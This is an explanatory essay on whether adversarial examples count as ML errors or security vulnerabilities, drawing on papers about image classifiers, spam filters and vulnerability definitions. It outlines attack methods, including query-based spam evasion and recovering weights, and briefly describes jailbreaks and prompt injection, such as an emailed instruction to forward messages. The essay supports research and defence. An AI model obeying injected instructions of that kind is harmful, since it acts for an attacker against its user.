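# Adversarial examples: a performance problem or a security problem?

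## What an adversarial example is and why its classification is disputed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or crafted so that an AI model produces a wrong or unwanted output. In the textbook case, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have built such inputs against image recognition, speech recognition and malware detection, and have published many attacks and defences. Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether the fault is an error like any other or a security vulnerability.

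Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers changed emails to get spam past linear filters. The term came around 2014, from work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on deep neural networks (models that pass an input through many layers of simple calculations). Before that, researchers mostly attacked spam filters and virus detectors, which are built to resist attackers. Afterwards they began to ask whether any application of machine learning was secure. Much of the disagreement comes from this wider scope, because it takes an argument to show that fooling a program that sorts holiday photographs is a security matter, as getting spam into an inbox clearly is.

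### The basic terms

A model here is a function f that takes an input x, such as a picture, and returns an output f(x), such as a label. A training algorithm fits the model's numerical settings to a set of examples. Developers usually judge the model by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on examples held back from training. Test accuracy predicts later performance only if later inputs come from the same source as the test examples, with the same frequencies. This assumption fails when an attacker chooses the input.

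The standard definition starts from an input x that the model gets right, with y as the right answer. The altered input x + d is an adversarial example if

‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ y.

Here d is the change, ‖d‖ is its size under some measure (a norm), and ε is a limit small enough that the right answer should still be y. Researchers mostly use three measures: the largest change to any single pixel, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the number of pixels that differ. Serban and colleagues call the choice among measures an open question.

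This condition describes an input that the model gets wrong close to one that it gets right, and a statistician could read it as a statement about accuracy in a small neighbourhood. It includes no attacker, motive or damage. Two further terms do involve an attacker. In an evasion attack, someone uses an adversarial example against a model already in operation (tampering with the training data is called poisoning). A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, the attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and see outputs.

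Those two situations differ less than they seem to, because an adversarial example built against one model often works against another. An attacker can therefore develop examples on a substitute model, although forcing the real target to produce one particular wrong label this way is much harder. Serban and colleagues also warn that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not resemble any real one.

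### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "yes" and a negative total means "no". If the total for some input is +2 and "yes" is correct, the input has a margin of 2.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.05 does the most harm by lowering each feature that has a positive weight and raising each one that has a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so a thousand of them lower it by 2.5, from 2 to −0.5, and the answer flips. A change of 0.04 per feature would be enough to bring the score to zero. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for a change that exactly reverses the score. In this case, it changes each feature by 0.08 and takes the score from 2 to −2.

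Suppose instead that a coin toss decides the direction of each change. Each change is still 0.05 in size, but their effects on the score now mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0025 × √1,000, or about 0.08. To flip the answer, more than 900 of the 1,000 tosses would have to land in the harmful direction, which has a probability below one in 10^138.

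Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule. The worst-case shift is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of features, so it grows in step with the number of features. The random shift grows only with the square root of that number. With the same weights and the same 0.05 change, the gap opens quickly:

| Features | Worst-case shift in score | Random shift (one standard deviation) |
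|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 0.8 |

Even a small colour photograph can have more than 100,000 features.

The effect also appears on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they changed every pixel by up to a quarter of the range between black and white, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits.

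Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason as the model in the example, because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that it failed. It reports that the original and altered inputs lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The example therefore shows how a thousand harmless changes can add up to a harmful one, but it does not settle why deep networks are so easy to fool. Serban and colleagues found no generally accepted explanation.

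Each camp can cite this result. Those who see adversarial examples as a performance problem will point out that the program ran as written, nobody got past a password, and the wrong answer followed from the learned weights whether or not anyone looked for it. Those who see them as a security problem will answer that chance would practically never have produced the failure, whereas an attacker who knows the 1,000 signs produces it on the first attempt. Hiding the weights gives limited protection, because an attacker who can read the exact score can nudge one feature at a time and recover every sign in about 1,000 queries. Those concerned mainly with the surrounding system will ask how a stranger came to control all 1,000 features.

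### The language-model relatives

Language models have related failures. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input, for instance in a web page or email, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began working together on prompts that would make it ignore its safety guidelines, as Musser, Spring and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023). Their report covers a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held in 2022.

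In all of these cases, somebody deliberately crafts an input to make a model in operation produce an output that its owner does not want. But two parts of the standard condition no longer apply. There is no small change d, since the attacker can write a page of text and has no original input to stay close to. There is also no single right label y, since a chatbot can answer a question well in many ways. A jailbroken answer may be accurate and still be unwanted because the developer has a rule against it.

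The same instruction can be legitimate or a prompt injection, depending on its source. "Forward this message to my accountant" is legitimate when the user types it and an attack when it arrives in an email that the user only wanted summarised. Whether the output is wrong depends on who had the authority to give the instruction, which test accuracy does not measure. Conventional security has a class of vulnerabilities that concern the separation of input data from code, but according to Musser and colleagues, the tactics used against them do not generally seem to work for AI models.

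### Definitions that pull in different directions

One might hope that the security profession's own definitions would decide the question. They make it harder.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A design decision can cause a vulnerability, so it need not be a programming mistake, but there must be a policy to violate. If "yes" in the worked example means "let this payment through", and the bank expects customers not to be able to choose the answer, then the weights meet the definition because they allow a violation of the bank's policy. If the same weights sort holiday photographs, it is hard to name a policy that a wrong answer would violate. Between these cases, people can disagree about whether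 there is an implicit policy.

CERT/CC took a broad view in March 2020, when it published a vulnerability note covering neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method. It called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm". The entry was unusual because it involved no particular product and no vendor to notify, and CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. CERT/CC recommended training models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out, and adding the usual layers of protection around any software. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), written with several of the people behind the note, is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public catalogue of known security flaws.

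The international standards bodies ISO and IEC start from a different place. They define information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and in the 2018 edition of their standard ISO/IEC 27000 they defined integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". Taken literally, this turns an accuracy failure into a security failure. A classifier that returns a wrong label has produced inaccurate information, and no attacker need have been involved. The draft revision by ISO/IEC (2025) kept the wording and listed human error, fire and flood among the threats to information security, next to espionage and sabotage. (The final revision, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), has replaced the 2018 edition and no longer serves as the general dictionary for the series.)

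The literal reading is too broad, though. It would count every smudged 7 that a model mistakes for a 1 as a security failure, and the word "security" would no longer distinguish security failures from other errors. Other definitions of integrity are narrower. The glossary entry *integrity* from ATIS, a telecommunications standards organisation, includes a sense limited to "protection against unauthorized modification or destruction of information". By that definition, the attacker in the worked example did not violate the classifier's integrity, because they changed their own input and not the classifier's weights.

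The same tension appears within *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, where Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) base a scheme for reporting AI security incidents on the 2018 ISO definitions. Their definition of an incident requires harm and a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it does not mention an attacker. Yet they ask whoever files a report to record the attacker's malicious intent, to make sure that the event was a security incident.

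### Sunglasses, and what depends on the answer

Musser and colleagues give the example of a face recogniser that fails to recognise a person wearing sunglasses. The person may be wearing them because the day is bright or to avoid being recognised. The image is the same either way, so only intent separates an adversarial example from an ordinary hard photograph. Musser and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to tell worrying attacks from neutral or even expected behaviour, and that there is often deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system.

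CERT/CC mentions physical eyeglass frames that cause a face recogniser to identify the wearer as a person of the attacker's choosing. These are more clearly an attack than plain sunglasses, which people ordinarily wear against the sun. For plain sunglasses, the result of the policy test depends on where the recogniser is used. A phone that stays locked when its owner wears them is a nuisance, but a checkpoint that lets a banned visitor through because of them has failed to do its job.

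Under CVE practice, such ambiguity is generally handled by letting product owners define what counts as a vulnerability in their own systems. Musser and colleagues point out that this works less well when one organisation owns the underlying model, another the fine-tuned version and a third the training algorithm.

Three positions have formed around the question:

- On the **performance view**, adversarial examples are model errors, and developers should measure and reduce them like other errors.
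- On the **security view**, they are vulnerabilities, because an attacker can find and exploit them at will.
- On the **system view**, organisations should meet the threat with controls around the model, and need a robust model only where those controls fail.

How an adversarial example is classified determines who is responsible for dealing with it. An error belongs to the team that trained the model, a vulnerability to the people who handle security reports, and a missing control to whoever designed the product. An outsider who finds an adversarial example may have trouble reporting it, because only 18% of the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explicitly recognise AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies.

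The classification also determines what people measure. The model that told 3s from 7s had a test accuracy of 98.4% but a robust accuracy of 1%. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the stated limit. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have a very different idea of the product from one who saw only the second. On the system view, the main measure is how much harm gets past the other safeguards, rather than either accuracy figure.

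The hardest disagreement is over when the fault counts as fixed. Developers who treat it as an error can stop when the error rate is low enough for the job. Security teams are used to patching flaws, and it is not clear what a patch for a model would be. In the worked example, the same 0.05 change can flip the classification of every input that scores within 2.5 of zero, so correcting one of them leaves the rest exposed. Retraining the model may be expensive and may reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Musser and colleagues add that it rarely guarantees against new vulnerabilities. They expect organisations to leave some models online with known vulnerabilities and limit the damage instead. On the system view, that can be a good outcome, because the operator can close the case if a second check stops the fraudulent payment, even though the classifier still gives the wrong answer.

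## The case for treating them as a performance problem

People who see adversarial examples as a performance problem accept that attackers exist. They argue that an attacker who fools a classifier has found a mistake it was already prone to make, and that the remedy is to make fewer mistakes. Most of the case comes from three papers published in 2018 and 2019. The models in those papers are small by today's standards, and later work has revised some of their conclusions.

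### Errors in noise and errors under attack

Random noise can also fool the linear classifier with 1,000 features in the worked example if the noise is large enough, which suggests that it differs from an attack in degree rather than in kind. When every feature changed by 0.05, an attacker always flipped the answer, while choosing the direction of each change by coin toss practically never did. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.54 replaces those random changes, the same classifier gets about 1% of the noisy copies wrong.

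People expect image classifiers to make mistakes on grainy pictures. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) based their argument in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* on those mistakes. They used a classifier's failure rate on grainy copies of a clean picture to estimate how close to the clean picture the nearest mistake should lie. They then asked whether adversarial examples lie any closer.

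The calculation starts with a clean image x and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear model, and lies at distance d from x. Then only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single number, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. The noisy copy lands on the wrong side when this number exceeds d, so the error rate is

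μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The number of pixels affects only how far the noise moves the picture. For n pixel values, the typical length of the noise is σ√n. Ford and colleagues calculate a length of about 5.54 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 3,072 values. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the length is about 39. The nearest error is still only 0.23 away, more than 160 times closer than a typical noisy copy. So if a classifier has a flat boundary and gets 99% of very grainy photographs right, it must have an error so near the clean photograph that nobody could see the difference.

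Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so the prediction could have failed. Ford and colleagues tested it on several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest mistake using projected gradient descent, an attack that alters the image step by step in whichever direction most increases the model's error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The network that departed from it most had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), and its mistakes were farther away than predicted.

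The predicted distance can be less accurate for individual images. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". That rate predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, but an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also use a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to show that at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the error rate allows. The five networks in the comparison were already close to that limit, so they could move errors much further from noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. The theorem covers only noisy images. For a clean photograph, where an attacker would usually start, the argument depends on the measured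 fit.

The link also showed up in training. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more accurate in noise, and training on noisy images made networks moderately harder to attack. Several published defences that had turned out not to work also failed to improve accuracy in noise, so a simple noise test could have exposed them. The one exception was an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which resisted small changes better but did not improve in noise. Ford and colleagues attributed this to a boundary that was not close to flat.

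Some of the most striking failures in the paper involved no attacker. One ImageNet network correctly classified 57% of images with the most severe level of noise, but only 10% after JPEG compression changed the same noisy images in ways that people find difficult to spot.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled visual task with a known boundary between the classes and nearly unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors lay mostly near the boundary, on images that people also find harder, while adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. But when Kindermans and Staats allowed only alterations that resulted in images the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the remaining ones resembled ordinary mistakes on difficult images. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

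At least in this task, most adversarial examples came from regions that the training data never covered. This weakens the claim that they are errors like any others, but gives some support to the claim that better data would remove them.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ford and colleagues connected two kinds of error but did not explain why networks are so sensitive to noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that training for accuracy rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including some too faint for people to see.

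They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the right label y:

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. The feature is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change d to each image:

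E[min over d of y · f(x + d)] > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on unmodified inputs but not on adversarially perturbed ones. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because it measures only how well a feature predicts the label on unmodified inputs.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues first built a training set that kept mainly robust features. They started from an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's internal activations matched those for the first image. The result received the first image's label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. They measured robust accuracy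 against changes of up to 0.25 and up to 0.5 in Euclidean length:

| Training method and data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, mainly robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
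| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the training data raised robust accuracy at the smaller limit from about 4% to 48%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points. Adversarial training did much better, and robust accuracy on this benchmark has risen since, but the result showed that training data strongly influences how easy a network is to fool.

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, the labels in this training set look wrong, such as "cat" on a clear picture of a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it scored 63.3% when they had picked the wrong classes at random and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, such as always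 changing dog to cat. Guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The fixed rule makes the test harder because the network learns to label pictures that look like dogs as "cat". If it relied on visible features, it would get real dogs wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from the faint patterns that the attack added. If those patterns were meaningless quirks of the attacked network, they would not have helped another network classify real photographs.

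This could also explain why an adversarial example built against one model often works against another. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the easiest to fool with examples built against the original network.

The result supports the performance view by identifying a cause of adversarial examples that does not involve attackers, and it suggests a remedy in the data and the training objective. It also weakens the most optimistic version of that view, which holds that adversarial examples will fade as models become more accurate. If fragile patterns raise accuracy, a developer who pursues accuracy alone has a reason to keep them.

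### The dispute over features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments, with replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the small changes contained visible features, and found some when the labels were random. A linear classifier limited to robust features learned enough from the mislabelled images to score 23.5% on the real test set. With the fixed rule it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, and Goh considered it plausible that non-robust features explained most of the original result under that rule.

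In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern. His attack aimed to change each image so that the target network would get it wrong while ten other networks would still get it right. The examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. With a standard attack, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his own examples, the new network scored 2.5% on correctly labelled images, compared with 23.7% with the standard attack.

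He also constructed a task with no fragile patterns to learn, in which a network classified images as black or white. The images had slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a good classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. It had been robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

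Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that such bugs exist. They had meant to claim only that fixing bugs would not be enough, because adversarial examples can also arise from useful patterns. They added that Nakkiran's examples supported their account of transfer, since the examples from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool new networks.

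The experiments have held up better than the interpretation. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), *Distill*'s commentators included initial sceptics who ended up replicating and extending the results. Fragile features are still the main explanation in *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster ways to train robust models. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as natural ones. It argues that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks for the cause in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both original categories and uses "adversarial bugs" for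 examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

Most of these answers are compatible with the performance view. The remedy for a bug in Nakkiran's sense is cleaner labels or less overfitting, and the remedy for a fragile feature is different data or a different training objective. Both are ordinary work for the team that trains the model. But the developers may not know which kind of error they have, and therefore which remedy to use.

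### Why would an attacker keep the change invisible?

The third argument concerns motive. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences shared much the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it only within a small limit. Many of these papers described the results as a matter of security. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attacker would have to play by those rules, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker has to preserve:

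| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
| Keep the content of a given input | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Supply something that looks innocent | A banned visitor in disguise passes a camera and guards |
| Deliver some payload | A spammer gets an advertisement into an inbox |
| Nothing in particular | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

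Viewers of pirated video will put up with odd cropping or a wide border, so a pirate has no reason to limit changes to a few brightness levels per pixel. Spammers write whatever gets through, rather than starting from a random email and editing it lightly.

The favourite example in the defence papers was a stop sign with subtle alterations that cause a self-driving car to misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers already need a control system that copes with a missing sign. It is not obvious that they should accept a classifier that is worse on normal signs to gain resistance to subtle changes.

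The paper describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Any defence that lowers accuracy on such inputs makes this attack easier. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered images from 4.75% to 9.17%, so an attacker using this method would have found nearly twice as many mistakes.

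Protection against small changes may not extend to crude ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits by drawing a line across each image at a random angle. The digits remained readable, but the attack needed a median of six tries to produce an error. When they altered background pixels instead, the model's accuracy fell to zero.

They conclude that errors found by an attacker's optimisation are "still just errors", worth removing where possible, and suggest that researchers present most work on small changes as a contribution to machine learning. This only partly supports the performance view, because they also urge researchers to study real attackers, such as spammers, pirates and thieves, under realistic rules. They dispute the security claim made for one kind of benchmark, which limits attackers to small changes. Their objection doesn't apply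 to jailbreaks and prompt injections, because the people who write those never had to keep a change small.

### When average and worst-case error come apart

The main reply to the performance view is that a lower average error does not guarantee a lower worst-case error. Ford and colleagues use a formula to connect the two. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% in noise, it puts the nearest error 0.23 away. Cutting the error rate to one in 10,000 increases that distance to 0.37, and cutting it to one in a billion increases it to 0.60. The error rate falls by a factor of ten million, but the nearest error ends up less than three times as far away. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.60 is less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

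Even if adversarial examples are no different in kind from ordinary errors, a product can reach an excellent error rate while an attacker who knows the model still finds errors close to every image. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound for an artificial dataset that links the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. According to Gilmer and colleagues' paper on attackers, an attacker could reliably find errors in that setting even when the test error rate was below one in a hundred million.

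Robust accuracy and standard test accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from zero to 70.9% at the larger perturbation limit but nearly doubled errors on unaltered images. Ford and colleagues do not think this contradicts their result, which links attacks to errors on noisy images and does not cover errors on unaltered ones. Still, a developer who checks only standard test accuracy could reject the more robust model as the worse one.

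Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper on attackers, included a dissent in it. He argued that ordinary uses depend on how often errors occur, while security also depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. He gave the example of an attack that computes a single altered copy of each image in one step. Those copies occupy no volume in the space of possible images, so random testing would never find one, yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability.

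A defender of the performance view can answer that developers should then measure the errors that attackers find. Robust accuracy already does this. It is a model's average accuracy on images after the worst permitted change to each, and a team can try to raise it like any other score. I think this answer works, but computing the score requires a threat model, because somebody has to decide what an attacker can change and by how much. Developers can't count on falling test error to take care of attackers, but the more modest claim that they can measure and improve resistance to attack still holds.

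### Data, tests and error budgets

In practice, developers who take this view would start with the data. They would correct wrong labels, add noisy and altered images to the training set, and remove fragile patterns where possible. Ford and colleagues found that this is difficult. After they trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images, it classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same kind of noise.

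Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence should also report accuracy under common corruptions, such as blur, fog and changes in contrast. They used a benchmark with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Under the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. Tests with small changes would have missed this weakness. Testing on corruptions also takes much less computation than an exact search for the nearest error, which is intractable in general.

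Gilmer and colleagues add that developers should use some types of alteration only for testing. A model can learn to cope with the distortions it was trained on, so success on those is little evidence that it will cope with others. They do not expect this to stop an intelligent attacker, since random alterations generally do less damage than ones an attacker chooses.

An error budget is the amount of failure an operator agrees to tolerate. To set one, the operator has to estimate which inputs will arrive and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. For example, a spam filter does more harm by losing an important email than by letting an advertisement through, so its designers can give the first error more weight.

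The same method can cover attacks. If a defence loses c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on inputs under attack, it raises overall accuracy when attacks make up more than c/(c + g) of all inputs. A defence that loses 3 points and gains 27 would therefore raise overall accuracy once attacks exceeded 10%. Goodfellow's part of the paper includes a real comparison of this kind, in which one defence was worth using only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was never the best choice, however often attacks occurred. These results depend on the strength of the ten-step attack used in the test, because a stronger attack would shrink the gain and raise the threshold.

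On this view, a model succeeds if its error rate stays within the budget across the inputs the product will receive, including types of distortion that its developers held back from training. It can succeed even if adversarial examples still exist. Ford and colleagues set a stricter condition for anyone who also wants security, because they expect no model to withstand worst-case changes until it is perfectly robust to average ones. The budget also assumes that the mix of inputs stays roughly as the operator estimated, but an attacker who finds one useful error can change that mix by sending the same input repeatedly.

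## The case for treating them as a security problem

An error budget depends on an estimate of which inputs the model will receive. People who hold the security view object that an attacker can choose those inputs and will pick ones the model gets wrong. The model fails on all of these, even if its error rate is low on inputs that arrive without regard to its weaknesses.

### One failure is enough

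Suppose that a filter gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs and that its mistakes are independent of one another. An ordinary user who sends 100 messages can expect about one mistake. An attacker needs only one and can keep trying. The chance that the filter correctly handles all of n attempts is 0.99^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^n.

With 300 attempts, that is about 95%. By the 69th attempt, the attacker is already more likely than not to have succeeded.

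The attacker can then send the same message to ten million addresses, and it gets through every time until somebody changes the filter. The filter's error rate is still 1% on ordinary mail, but it is close to 100% on the attacker's mail.

A better filter lengthens the attacker's search only in proportion to the drop in its error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for the same 95% chance, and at 0.01% about 30,000. Cutting errors by a factor of a hundred may take the model's developers a great deal of work, while the attacker only has to run a script a hundred times as long.

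Real attempts are not independent, though, and this can help the defender a good deal. Three hundred versions of one advertisement share most of their content, so a filter that blocks the first will probably block many of the others. Suppose it catches every version of half of all advertisements and misses 2% of the versions of the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but a spammer with one advertisement now has only a 50% chance of getting some version through in 300 attempts. If the filter instead misses every version of 1% of advertisements and no version of the rest, rewording does not help and the chance stays at 1%. The operator may also notice the attempts and block the sender.

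On the other hand, the calculation is for an attacker who guesses blindly. A real attacker can see which attempts got through and adjust the next one. Whether this outweighs the overlap between attempts depends on the filter. Some of the earliest measurements come from spam.

### From spam filters to neural networks

The general problem is much older than machine learning. Evans (2018) began a keynote at a security workshop, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, with the Trojan horse, which the Trojans mistook for a gift.

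In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied a trick that spammers were already using, adding words that mostly occur in legitimate email. They trained two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Like the linear classifier in the worked example, both filters give each word a weight and block a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

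Adding random dictionary words to an email made it look more like spam, on average, because so many spammers were already padding their messages with them. Blind retries can therefore do much worse than the formula predicts.

Choosing the words carefully worked far better. A spammer without access to the filter could compare public English text with an archive of spam and pick words that were relatively more common in the public text. A spammer who could send test messages needed fewer words. This spammer starts with one blocked message and one that gets through, then changes words until two messages differ by a single word but get different verdicts. The blocked message is probably just over the threshold. The spammer adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that gets it through is a good word. A longer version of the search also finds the strongest good words.

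| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found | 59, after 3,083 tests | 20, after 4,262 tests |
| Strongest good words | 29, after 61,982 tests | 9, after 68,987 tests |

When both filters were set to block the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it was easier to attack with test messages, and nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it half the time. A team that compared the filters by error rate alone would have chosen the one more vulnerable to this attack.

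Lowd and Meek also considered how many test messages a spammer could justify sending. A spammer who wants to reach ten million inboxes can justify 100,000 tests, which is one for every hundred emails delivered. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests may be too many. The danger depends on both how hard it is to find a message that gets through and how often the attacker can reuse it.

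Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. The query attacks had reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After they retrained the filters on messages with good words added, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. This supports the performance view, since retraining is ordinary machine learning work. But the experiment showed that the filters could recover from a kind of attack the defenders had already seen, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that operators would retrain faster than spammers found new words.

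The spammers did move on, and in 2005 they began putting their text inside images, according to *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning (Biggio and Roli, 2017). Defenders responded with software that reads text in pictures, spammers added random noise to make the text harder for the software to read, and defenders trained new classifiers on the visual features of the images. Image spam has since declined, but spammers have kept inventing other tricks.

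Biggio and Roli want designers to simulate attacks before deploying a system, because a defender who waits for each new trick is always behind the attacker. They describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to get something past the system, to make it useless for legitimate users, or to extract private information. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned weights. Capability is whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the inputs, and which changes they can make without breaking the attack. The good-word spammer, for example, wants any advertisement to get through, knows roughly how people write email, and can add anything that does not spoil the sales pitch.

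With such a description, the designer can treat the attack as an optimisation problem and look for the permitted change that best serves the attacker's goal. Biggio and Roli recommend repeating this with larger and larger permitted changes and plotting how accuracy falls. They also reject the idea that an adversarial example should be as close as possible to the original. An attacker who can make a larger change than the minimum needed would rather use it to make the model confidently wrong, which also makes the example more likely to work on other models.

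The disagreement over classification arose partly because the research has two origins. Around 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently developed similar attacks that follow a model's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. Biggio's group was trying to get past malware detectors and spam filters, while Szegedy's group wanted to see what deep networks had learned. Szegedy's group expected that changing a network's answer would take a visible change to the object or its background, and was surprised to find that nearly invisible changes were enough.

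### When the attacker knows the defence

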